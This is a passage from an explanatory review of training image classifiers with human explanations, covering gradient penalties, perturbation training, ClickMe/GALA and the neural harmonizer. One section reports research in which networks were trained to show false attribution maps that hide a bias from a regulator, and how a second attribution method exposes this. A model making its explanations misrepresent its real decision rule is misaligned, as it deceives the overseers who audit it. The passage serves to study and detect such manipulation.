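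Heo and colleagues found that real training can produce something close to this. They trained a three-layer network on points in a plane and penalised its gradient along the vertical axis, which it was supposed to ignore. The decision boundary became nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so a large vertical move could still change the answer. The boundary straightened only when they also strongly penalised large weights (the β term of the RRR loss), which makes the whole function smoother. They also derived the effect for a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions. Even with zero gradient at every training point, the prediction drifts as the irrelevant feature changes, and it drifts less only if the functions are very smooth.

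Smoothing also flattens the network's response to the features it needs. On the pictures half-filled with a decoy, the gradient penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit half. Much of the reduction came from shrinking the gradients on both halves.

The plant data provide a more realistic test of the penalty's limits. Heo and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the background of the leaf pictures and measured accuracy averaged over the two classes. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

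| Training | Weak noise (1) | Medium noise (10) | Strong noise (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.8% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.6% | 68.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient penalty and altered backgrounds | 69.8% | 69.5% | 67.5% |

With weak noise, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 12 points over training on labels alone, though the labels-only accuracy varied by that much between runs. The penalty gave almost no gain with strong noise. The network that had also trained on altered backgrounds barely lost accuracy as the noise grew.

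### Training on altered pictures

The alternative that Heo and colleagues propose uses the same human masks but leaves the attribution map out of the loss. If the marked pixels are irrelevant, then changing them shouldn't change the answer, so the network trains on pictures in which they have changed. With $M=1$ at relevant pixels and $M=0$ elsewhere, the loss for one picture is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+(1-M)\,\epsilon),y\big)$$

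Here $\ell$ is the label loss and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the highest loss that changes within that limit can produce.

Heo and colleagues approximate this worst case in two ways. The first is a seven-step search that changes the irrelevant pixels at each step in the direction that raises the loss. It is simple but can miss the true worst case. The second, interval bound propagation, passes each pixel's full permitted range through the network layer by layer to compute limits on the class scores. These limits hold for every permitted alteration, but they become too loose to be useful in large networks.

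They compared both with the gradient penalty on three data sets. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The groups are the digits for the decoy pictures, the two classes for the plants, and combinations of diagnosis and coloured patch for the skin lesions.

| Training | Half-picture decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
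| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Training on altered pictures beat the gradient penalty in every column, but only slightly on the decoys, where combining the two made by far the largest difference. Part of the reason is the number of irrelevant pixels. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label, while one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. A linear model trained with random noise of variance 1 added to each irrelevant feature gives the relevant one a weight of only $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 50% with 10 irrelevant features and 1% with 990, because the model can recover the label by averaging the many noisy copies. The gradient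 penalty acts on all these features at once, so it complements the alterations.

Heo and colleagues also tried six ImageNet classes, with about 600 photographs on which annotators had identified the irrelevant regions. The network trained on labels alone classified 96.4% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 87.5% when noise covered the irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty made the network a little less sensitive to the noise but lowered these figures to 88.3% and 82.2%. The network trained with both worst-case search and the penalty scored 94.6% and 93.8%, so it learned to ignore the background while losing less than 2 points on ordinary pictures. The test set had only about 150 pictures, so small differences mean little.

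Altering the pictures takes more computation than using the gradient penalty alone. On the skin lesions, training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as with labels alone, 3.5 times with the penalty and interval bounds, 4.9 times with worst-case search, and 7 times with the penalty and worst-case search.

Later work also tries to make the signal less local. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which shares two authors with the 2023 study, uses a single objective to train for stable explanations and against shortcuts. It reports 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses attribution only to find small regions that change the network's decision, then builds altered training images from them.

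### Networks trained to show a false map

Because of locality, a network could satisfy the penalty by accident. Juyeon Heo, who later led the perturbation study, showed with Joo and Moon in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) that a network can also be trained to display a false map on purpose. In their hypothetical example, a developer's income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place but changes the model until its explanations no longer reveal it, and a regulator who inspects them finds nothing wrong.

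To test whether this was possible, they took three networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training with the usual label loss plus λ times

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(A_i-m_i)^2$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution at location $i$, $d$ is the number of locations, and $m_i$ is 1 where the map should be bright and 0 elsewhere. With a human importance map as $m$, this would be an ordinary explanation penalty that matches the whole map. Heo, Joo and Moon instead chose a frame along the edge of the picture, where there is usually nothing to recognise.

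In ResNet50, this moved the Grad-CAM map to the frame in 97.3% of 10,000 validation pictures, judged by a threshold the researchers set, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. In VGG19, an older network, it succeeded in 89.2% of pictures, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5%. The networks had not trained on these pictures, so they had not simply memorised the new maps.

A related penalty swapped the explanations of two classes. On composite pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, ResNet50's explanation map for "elephant" moved to the fire engine in 76.0% of cases, and its map for "fire engine" moved to the elephant in 87.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, at 75.9%. The swap failed almost completely on the third network, DenseNet121.

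Heo, Joo and Moon checked whether a manipulated network had really begun to use different evidence. They had trained a DenseNet121 to lower the attribution of the pixels that were originally most important. They then altered pixels in order of importance and measured how far the class score dropped. When they followed the original map, the scores of the original and manipulated networks dropped almost identically. When they followed the manipulated map, the scores dropped less than when they altered pixels in random order. The manipulated network was still using much the same evidence as before, even though its map highlighted different pixels.

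A penalty applied in good faith can have the same form as one meant to deceive, and training works the same way in both cases. A model can therefore reach a low explanation penalty and good accuracy without changing its decision rule. In the coloured-square case of Dembinsky and colleagues, the map moved onto the garment but became less faithful, which suggests that this can happen without any intent to deceive.

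The manipulation experiments don't show how often a network changes its explanation map without changing the rule it uses to classify. The frame of an image contains little useful evidence, so a network couldn't have relied on it and stayed accurate. Changing the map alone was the only way to satisfy both terms of the loss. When a person marks the object, the network can also lower the penalty by using the object. Heo, Joo and Moon also started from networks that already had a working rule, whereas a penalty applied from the first training step can influence which rule the network learns, as it did on Decoy MNIST.

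### Checking whether the decision rule has changed

The easiest check is to use a second attribution method, since this needs no new pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. After the training that moved ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps to the frame, the maps from this second method had moved in only 0.8% of pictures, so comparing the two would have exposed the manipulation. In DenseNet121, however, the same training also moved the map based on the plain gradient at a late layer in 92.1% of pictures, so two methods that both depend on gradients can be wrong in the same way.

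SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, was harder to manipulate. VGG19 lost about 10% of its top-five accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct class is among its five best guesses) before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. Because SmoothGrad measures the gradient at many points around the picture, its maps are also less local.

Occlusion tests the network directly by covering part of a picture and recording how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions: comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the highest-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those features are kept. The results of these tests can differ from what a map appears to show. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter,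 Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour, with a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that became inconsistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. They used radiologists' tumour outlines only to evaluate the maps.

With the penalty, the brightest point of the map lay on the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of attribution on the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. The tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The average score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 when pixels were restored in order of importance, but worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 when they were deleted (lower is better). A third test, which removed whole regions, stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues used one data set and one random seed, so the small differences prove little, but the better-placed maps brought no consistent gain in faithfulness. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*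 (2026) raises the related concern that such training can make a network's explanations consistent under rotation or shifting while its predictions remain sensitive to the change.

Occlusion has its own weakness, because a picture with a grey patch is unlike anything the network saw in training. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that the score of an altered picture may depend on internal features that the network didn't use for the original. A counterfactual picture reduces this problem by changing only the suspected cue, such as by putting the same cow on a different background.

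*Stable but Wrong* (2026) applied this check to a network that had learned to use a small patch as a cue for automobiles. Adding the patch to 9,000 pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's answers, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the shortcut. This measures reliance on the patch without using an attribution map. Heo and colleagues instead removed the coloured patch beside benign lesions in their skin pictures, filling the area with the picture's average colour. Accuracy on these lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but they suggest that networks trained on altered patches still used the patches to some extent.

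Some cues can't be pasted in or painted over because they are too mixed in with the rest of the image. For chest X-rays, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used an image generator to show the same patient from a different view. The generated images revealed models' reliance on the view even when the test set had the same bias as the training set. The method depends on strong assumptions about what would stay the same in the other view, and real data probably violate some of them.

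Training on the altered pictures can also correct the network. When the view was most strongly tied to the diagnosis, adding generated X-rays to the training data reduced how often changing the view altered the diagnosis, from 59.3% to 11.5%. In *Stable but Wrong*, training on counterexamples reduced the share of answers changed by the patch from 33.5% to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Both methods require someone to identify the cue first.

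## ClickMe and an attention network taught by human players

People can mark the features a network should use even if they don't know which shortcut it has learned. Linsley, Scheibler and colleagues (2018), in *Global-and-local attention networks for visual recognition*, collected such marks for nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs through an online game called ClickMe, then used them to train a network with a new attention module. The final version appeared in 2019 as *Learning what and where to attend*. Nobody had planted a shortcut in these photographs, and the test and training photographs came from the same source, so unlike in Decoy MNIST, the design did not guarantee that following the human marks would raise accuracy.

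### Painting for a network that guesses

ClickMe players saw a photograph with its class name above it and painted over the parts they thought were most informative for recognising the object. After the first click, the game placed a "bubble" of 14 by 14 pixels wherever the cursor went until the round ended, so players had to choose their path carefully. The game showed the painted parts to VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and covered the rest with noise. It enlarged each bubble to 21 by 21 pixels for the network to speed up recognition. The round ended when the correct class was among the network's top five predictions, or after 7 seconds. Players earned more points for faster recognition and none if time ran out. The network recognised the object in about half of the rounds.

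The game ran from February to September 2017 and included 25 contests with gift cards for the top scorers. Its 1,235 players produced 472,946 importance maps of 196,499 pictures, or about 2.4 per picture, so a typical map depends on very few people. On animals, players nearly always painted the face, even on snakes. On vehicles, they preferred the front and parts such as wheels and cockpits. ClickMe maps are therefore more selective than boxes or masks.

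ClickMe grew out of Clicktionary, a game for two human players described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017). The teacher uncovered parts of a picture, and the student, who started with a blank screen, typed the name of the object. They swapped roles after every round. Players agreed very closely: across three experiments, the average maps from random halves of the players had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.88. But two people had to be online at once, and 72 players covered fewer than 300 pictures. ClickMe replaced the student with a network, which allowed it to cover several hundred times as many.

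### Whether the painted parts matter to people

ClickMe maps are noisier than Clicktionary maps. When two players painted the same picture, their maps had an average correlation of 0.58. When they painted different pictures, it was still 0.18, probably because people tend to paint near the middle. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses ClickMe maps to train ordinary architectures. It reports that the average of all the maps, which reflects only this centre bias, matched people better than half of the 84 networks tested did when it was used as the prediction for every picture.

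Players could agree with each other and still be wrong about what makes an object recognisable, so Linsley and colleagues showed partly hidden pictures to 120 new participants and asked whether each one contained an animal. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had to press a key within 550 milliseconds of its appearance, which left little time for reasoning. One group of 60 saw the parts that ClickMe maps ranked highest. The other 60 saw the parts that ranked highest in Salicon, a data set that uses mouse movements instead of eye tracking to record where people look in a picture when they have no task. Both kinds of map revealed the same number of pixels, and a scrambled version of the picture filled the rest.

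Participants reached their best performance when 40% of the ClickMe features were visible, or 6% of the picture's pixels. With 63% of the Salicon features visible, or 9% of the pixels, they were barely better than chance, and they didn't reach their best performance until they saw the whole picture.

The painted parts are clearly enough for this task, but Salicon is a weak baseline because people looking around freely may be drawn to something conspicuous that is irrelevant to the question. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) made a harder comparison, using attribution maps from a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. The study's website uncovered 102 photographs step by step, in the order given by one of the maps, and 76 people signed up to name the objects. They succeeded in 81% of rounds with ClickMe maps, 84% with layer-wise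 relevance propagation and 75% with occlusion, while seeing similar numbers of pixels. Yet the relevance maps correlated only weakly with the ClickMe maps, and the occlusion maps hardly at all.

So people can recognise an object from parts that the ClickMe players didn't choose. A network whose map differs from the human one may also still follow a reasonable rule, as the smile detector that used the nose did.

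### Did the players learn what the network likes?

Points depended on VGG16, so players had a reason to paint whatever it responded to. VGG16 had trained on all of ImageNet. If its responses had influenced the maps, this would undermine the experiment, because a new network trained on the maps would be learning partly from VGG16 rather than from people.

Linsley and colleagues reply that players had little opportunity to learn such a strategy. They played 380 rounds on average, while the game had 1,000 classes, and they didn't know how the game showed their painted regions to the network. They also didn't improve. The 200 most active players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second half. Their success rate rose from 49.3% in their first ten rounds to 52.2% in the next ten, but the increase was not statistically significant.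 Players' maps also resembled each other more than they resembled the maps of typical networks.

These figures are evidence against gradual learning, but VGG16 could still have influenced players from the first round, because it decided when a round ended and so how much of the object a player painted. A comparison with Clicktionary, where the student was human, tests this more directly. On ten pictures used in both games, the two sets of maps correlated at 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 between two separate Clicktionary experiments. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that replacing the human student changed what people painted.

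### The GALA module and its loss

In a convolutional network, an attention module computes numbers that strengthen or weaken the feature maps before they go on to the next layer. The attention network described here builds on the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module, which was the basis of the winning entry in the 2017 ImageNet competition. The SE module averages each feature map over the whole picture, passes the averages through two small layers, and returns one number per feature map. It can therefore strengthen a fur detector, for example, only across the whole picture.

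The global-and-local attention module, GALA, keeps this global path and adds a local one, which looks at all the feature maps at a single location and gives that location a score. If $g_c$ is the global number for feature map $c$ and $S_{hw}$ is the local score at row $h$ and column $w$, the module computes

$$A_{hwc}=\tanh\big(a_c\,(g_c+S_{hw})+m_c\,g_c\,S_{hw}\big)$$

and multiplies the activity of feature map $c$ at that location by $A_{hwc}$. Training sets $a_c$ and $m_c$, which determine how far the two paths add up and how far they multiply. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the module can also reverse the sign of a feature. Linsley and colleagues put GALA modules into six middle and upper layers of a ResNet-50, where the feature maps have 14 by 14 cells.

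The module can learn from labels alone. To add human guidance, they first reduced its output to one number per location, $\bar A_{hw}=\sqrt{\sum_c A_{hwc}^2}$, and then trained the network with

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|}-\frac{\bar A^l}{\|\bar A^l\|}\right\|$$

where $R^l$ is a blurred ClickMe map, resized to fit layer $l$. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so the explanation penalty depends only on the pattern. It is zero for each layer where the patterns match and $\sqrt2$ where they don't overlap at all. This is a penalty of the family that matches the whole map, but $\bar A$ comes from the forward pass, so training needs no second derivatives. Once training is over, the network produces its own attention and needs no human map.

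The penalty controls how strongly the module acts at each location, regardless of direction, so a strongly negative value counts as attention just as a strongly positive one does. ResNet-50's shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, also bypass the module. A network could therefore display human-like attention and still use some information from locations it appears to ignore.

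### How much came from the module and how much from people

The main comparison used only pictures that had ClickMe maps, with 329,036 picture–map pairs for training and 17,581 for testing. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) points out that there are fewer different pictures than pairs, because some pictures occur several times with different maps. Another experiment used all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, about 15% of which had maps. All networks started from random weights.

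The table gives the share of test pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong, and the human alignment score on the ClickMe test pictures. The score here is the correlation between the network's map and the human map, divided by 0.58, the correlation between two players.

| Network | Error, ClickMe pictures | Human alignment score | Error, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no attention | 63.7% | 44% | 28.6% |
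| ResNet-50 with SE | 66.2% | 64% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50 with GALA | 53.9% | 64% | 27.3% |
| GALA and boxes | 58.1% | 76% | 27.2% |
| GALA and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% | 26.2% |

Adding the GALA module to ResNet-50 and training it with human maps lowered the error on the ClickMe pictures by 14.4 points. The module accounts for 9.8 of these points and the maps for the other 4.6, so about two thirds of the improvement required no human guidance. On all of ImageNet, the module lowered the error by 1.3 points and the maps by another 1.1. SE achieved most of the module's benefit there, with an error only 0.2 points higher than GALA's.

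The 4.6-point improvement on the test pictures is the safer estimate of the maps' contribution. The maps lowered the error by more on the validation pictures, from 55.9% to 46.1%, but Linsley and colleagues had used those pictures to choose the penalty weight λ and the best point in training. They chose λ = 6, which improved both accuracy and the resemblance to human maps. For the runs on all of ImageNet, which used different hardware and a different training routine, λ was 0.00001.

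The smaller benefit on the larger training set is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' bound, under which explanations matter less when labels are plentiful. But the two experiments don't isolate the effect of training set size, because they also differed in the share of pictures with maps and in the training routine.

### Boxes in place of painted maps

An extra loss term can help training for reasons unrelated to its content, as the meaningless masks on Decoy MNIST showed. Linsley and colleagues did not include a control trained on random maps, though later work on visual question answering did. They did make the human maps less precise by replacing each one with the smallest rectangle enclosing its painted area.

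With these boxes, the error on the ClickMe pictures was 4.2 points higher than with GALA alone, and the error on all of ImageNet hardly changed. So not every map improves accuracy, and the gain from ClickMe maps depended on detail that the boxes had lost, though two other explanations remain possible. Linsley and colleagues had tuned λ for the painted maps, which may have put the boxes at a disadvantage. A painted map is also a small soft blob, which might be an easier target than a large rectangle even in the wrong place. Training with painted maps from other pictures would have tested this second explanation.

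The box-trained network also had a higher human alignment score than GALA alone (76% versus 64%), despite its higher error. SE and GALA had equal alignment scores, but their errors on the ClickMe pictures were 12 points apart. Closer agreement with people therefore didn't reliably come with better accuracy among these few networks.

Another control trained a ResNet-50 without an attention module, using a penalty to pull the activity of its ordinary feature maps towards the ClickMe maps. First-guess error fell from 63.7% to 61.3%, but the share of pictures whose class was missing from the top five guesses rose from 40.7% to 41.4%. Linsley and colleagues judged this network comparable to one trained without the maps. But its human alignment score dropped from 44% to 31%, the same score two players get when they paint unrelated pictures (0.18 divided by 0.58). The penalty didn't make the network's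 map more human, so this result is little evidence of whether an ordinary network would gain from a human-like map.

### What the trained network attends to

The attention that GALA learned from players carried over to new pictures. Linsley and colleagues tested it on 2,055 photographs of animals and vehicles from COCO, a separate data set with object outlines. After equalising the number of highlighted pixels, they measured the overlap between the strongest attention and the object, as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was 0.26 with ClickMe training and 0.03 without.

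The penalty had trained this attention directly, so maps from a different method are more informative. In SmoothGrad maps, the network with ClickMe training put more weight on faces, tyres and headlights, while the one without put more on bodies and surroundings. This suggests that the evidence the network used had changed along with its attention, but the comparison was made only by looking at examples. The controls varied the maps and the architecture but not the pictures, so they can't show how much accuracy either network would lose on animals against unfamiliar backgrounds.

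Researchers have since used the maps mostly to compare networks with people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) uses them to track how human-like successive generations of networks are, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies them to classifiers built on an image-generating model.

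## The neural harmonizer and human-like strategies on ImageNet

GALA used a special attention module to learn from human guidance. When Linsley and colleagues instead penalised the feature maps of an ordinary ResNet-50, its map became less like the human ones. In 2022, Fel and colleagues used the ClickMe maps again, but applied the penalty to the input gradient, which any differentiable network has. They first found that the most accurate existing networks matched the human maps rather poorly. They then trained four networks with the new penalty, called the neural harmonizer, and reported that both the match and the accuracy improved.

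### Scoring 84 networks against the ClickMe maps

The comparison used 84 networks already trained for ImageNet. Most were convolutional. The set also included ten vision transformers, 13 networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool a network), and smaller groups trained on extra data or without labels.

For each ImageNet validation picture in ClickMe, Fel and colleagues averaged the players' maps and computed the network's input gradient. They chose the input gradient because it works the same way for every network and has no settings to tune. They then took the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two maps, which compares how the maps rank the pixels and ignores the size of the scores. To find out how well people agree, they split the players into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' maps. The average was 0.66, so

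$$\text{human alignment score}=\frac{\rho(\text{network},\text{people})}{0.66}$$

A network that scores 100% matches the players' average map as well as one half of the players matches the other half. Scores above 100% are possible because the average over all players is less noisy than the average over half of them. The score can't be compared with GALA's 89%, which came from a different kind of map and a divisor of 0.58.

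DenseNet121, a convolutional network from 2016, was the best match, but it scored only 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 84 models, at 85.8%, and scored 22%. BagNet33, which classifies a picture from many small patches, also scored 22%, with an accuracy of only 63%.

These scores are low. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat the average of all ClickMe maps, which is a weak baseline because it reflects only the bias towards the centre.

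Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the human alignment score tended to fall as accuracy rose, which Fel and colleagues call a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Many inaccurate networks also had low scores, but no network trained in the usual way combined the highest accuracy with the highest alignment score, so the trade-off is a boundary more than a straight line. The same boundary appeared with the 200 pictures from the Clicktionary game, whose maps are more reliable.

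One objection is that the score may partly measure how noisy a network's gradient is. Input gradients often look speckled, more so in some architectures than in others, so two networks could use the same evidence and still get different scores. Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which removes most fine speckle, and the trade-off remained. Noise is therefore a less likely explanation, but the scores still depend on the attribution method, as Bang and colleagues found with boxes.

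If the trade-off is real, there are at least two possible reasons. Some networks may have become better than people at ImageNet by using helpful evidence that people overlook, or they may have learned shortcuts, which can't be detected with ImageNet's own test images. Fel and colleagues consider shortcuts at least as likely, because ImageNet's labels contain errors and a very high score on them is hard to interpret.

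### The harmonizer loss

For a picture with a human map $\phi$ and an input gradient $g$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the last is the usual penalty on large weights. The middle term is the explanation penalty, which is the kind that matches the whole map.

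$P_i$ is level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid of the map. Level 1 is the map itself, and each further level is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. The pyramid is there because ClickMe maps are not accurate to the pixel. At the coarse levels, a network's attribution still counts as close if it is slightly to one side of the painted spot.

The function $z$ standardises each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The superscript + then replaces negative values, which mark locations of below-average importance, with zero. Differences among these unimportant locations therefore don't add to the loss, but strong attribution where people painted little still does.

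This example uses a row of four cells to show how these parts work together. The human map is (0, 0, 0, 4), and the coarse level averages neighbouring pairs of cells, without the blur.

| Network's map | Penalty at full resolution | Penalty at half resolution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0.004), right place but faint | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 4, 0), one cell off | 2.45 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), far off | 2.45 | 1.41 |

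At full resolution, the loss is the same whether the model's attribution falls just outside the region people marked or far from it. The loss is lower for the closer attribution only at the coarse level, so training can use that difference to move the attribution toward the marked region.

The first row shows the effect of standardisation. A network can lower the RRR loss by making all its gradients smaller, but this doesn't lower the harmonizer's penalty, because a map a thousand times fainter has the same standardised form. Large gradients everywhere don't raise the penalty either if they have the right pattern, so it limits how strongly the network responds to the background only relative to the object.

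Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet. For the roughly 85% of training pictures without a ClickMe map, they dropped the explanation penalty and kept the other two loss terms. Training one network took about a day on eight Google TPU cores.

### Higher scores and, mostly, higher accuracy

The four networks were VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT). The ViT changed most. Its human alignment score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to about 0.48), and its top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its top-ranked label is correct, rose by about 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet50 made similar gains. EfficientNetB0's maps also became much closer to the human maps, but its accuracy hardly improved.

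A bias towards the middle of the picture can't explain these scores. The average ClickMe map scored lower than half of the 84 networks, so it must have scored below DenseNet121's 38%. To reach 72.6%, a network has to track where the object's important parts are in each picture.

The rise in accuracy is harder to attribute to the human maps, because that requires a comparison with the same network trained in the same way without them. The harmonized networks were trained with their own recipe, which included mixup (blending pairs of pictures and their labels) and a particular schedule of step sizes. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 reached their published accuracy when trained with this recipe on labels alone, so the recipe probably did not cause the gains in these two networks. They report no such check for the ViT or EfficientNetB0. Vision transformers are known to be sensitive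 to the training recipe when they learn from ImageNet alone, so the ViT's gain, the largest in the study, is also one of the least certain.

They also don't report a random-map control, which would give each picture another picture's ClickMe map to separate the effect of the maps' content from that of the penalty itself. Training this way could hardly produce a score of 72.6%, for the same reason that the average map can't, but it might well raise accuracy. A penalty that pushes gradients towards a few smooth blobs could regularize the network wherever the blobs are. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that one penalty helped almost as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones.

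The maps could still provide a real benefit despite the trade-off among the 84 networks, because that trade-off appears across networks that differ in architecture, size and training data, whereas harmonization changes the training of one architecture. Pukdee and colleagues' bound may explain such a benefit, since a correct explanation narrows the choice among models that fit the labels equally well. This would matter most for a network with few built-in assumptions about images. Fel and colleagues suspect that their method suits transformers, which lack convolutional networks' built-in preference for local patterns, but with only four networks this remains a guess.

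Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), repeats the claim in strong terms, saying that the networks adopt human strategies and also become more accurate. The scores alone can't establish the claim about strategies. The loss trains the input gradient to match ClickMe maps, and the human alignment score measures that same match, so a high score on new pictures shows that the training generalised but not that the network decides differently.

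Fel and colleagues also computed a second kind of map, attention rollout, for both versions of the ViT, and the results give reason for caution. The rollout of the ordinary ViT correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.393, and that of the harmonized ViT at 0.38. Harmonization therefore greatly changed the map used in the loss but did not make attention rollout any more human-like. Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonization changes how the ViT combines visual information into a decision, but not how it allocates attention. The same result would be expected if training had mainly changed the gradient map, as it did in the networks that Heo, Joo and Moon trained to produce a false one.

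### Judging animals from partly revealed pictures

We can decide between these readings only by looking at the networks' answers. Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them whether pictures showed an animal. The 200 pictures came from Clicktionary, and none were in ClickMe. Half showed animals, such as border collies, great white sharks and bald eagles, and half showed vehicles, such as school buses and speedboats.

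Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the object pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important. The visible region started at the most important pixel and grew outwards, favouring other important pixels. It was always centred in the frame and surrounded by scrambled noise. All pictures were greyscale so that people couldn't use colour to identify the object. People had 550 milliseconds to answer, as in the earlier test of the ClickMe maps, and nobody saw the same picture twice.

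The networks classified the same pictures. If a network's first guess among the 1,000 ImageNet classes was any kind of animal, it counted as "animal". Fel and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of the object revealed, for people and for each network. They divided each curve by the accuracy on complete pictures, because the time limit kept people from perfect scores. The normalized curves show how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important parts became visible.

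The ordinary networks again showed a trade-off between accuracy and similarity to humans, with the inaccurate BagNet33 having the curve closest to the human one. Harmonized networks did not show this trade-off. The harmonized ViT combined high ImageNet accuracy with one of the most human-like curves, while the ordinary ViT needed more of the object to be visible than people did before it could answer correctly.

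The closer match between the network's answers and people's is the best evidence in the study that harmonization changed the decision rule. The loss contains nothing about partly hidden pictures or the distinction between animals and vehicles. If training had only rearranged the gradient map, we would not expect the answers to become more like people's.

It is less clear how far the rule changed. The visible parts were those that people consider important, which the harmonizer had trained the networks to respond to. The networks could have learned to recognise a dog from its face and still use the grass whenever it was visible. Showing them only the parts that people ignored, or the same dog on an unusual background, would have tested this, but Fel and colleagues report neither test. They also do not report decision curves for networks trained with the same recipe on labels alone. Mixup trains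 a network on pictures in which two objects partly obscure each other, which may help it with incomplete pictures even without human maps.

The experiment also provides a rare test of whether networks with more human-like maps make more human-like decisions. Across the ordinary networks, the ClickMe score had a correlation of 0.51 with how closely the decision curve matched people's. The correlation for the Clicktionary score was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though the masks came from the Clicktionary maps. With the harmonized networks included, the correlations rose to 0.68 and 0.53. Agreement between maps is therefore a rough guide to agreement in behaviour.

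### Harmonized networks and the visual cortex of monkeys

Later work from the same laboratory tested the networks against brain recordings, which are further from their training. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that primates rely on to recognise objects. Two monkeys each saw 14 pictures while electrodes recorded about 30 neurons at a site. The pictures appeared at many positions relative to the point the monkey was looking at, so the recordings show which parts of a picture each neuron responded to.

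The test measures how well a network's internal activity predicts the neurons' activity. For each layer of the network, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict the neurons' responses from that layer's activity, then checked its predictions on images left out of the fit. They divided the resulting correlation by the highest value that the noise in the recordings allows, and kept the best layer's result.

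They did this for 135 ordinary networks and found a trade-off too. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%. Training without labels or for robustness to attacks made no difference. Six harmonized networks, including a ConvNeXt and two types of transformer hybrid, predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 at all three recording sites, but still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

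The training used no recordings from monkey neurons, so this is evidence that harmonization changes a network's internal features as well as its gradient map. However, the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always painted the faces of animals. A network trained to give weight to faces should predict such neurons better, even if it has not become more like a primate in other respects. When the researchers looked for the features behind the predictions, parts of faces, heads and arms accounted for most of them in a harmonized ResNet-50, while backgrounds and simple edges were prominent in the ordinary one. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons could bias the results, but point out that the trade-off, though not the benefit of harmonization, also appears in three public data sets recorded from neurons not chosen for faces.

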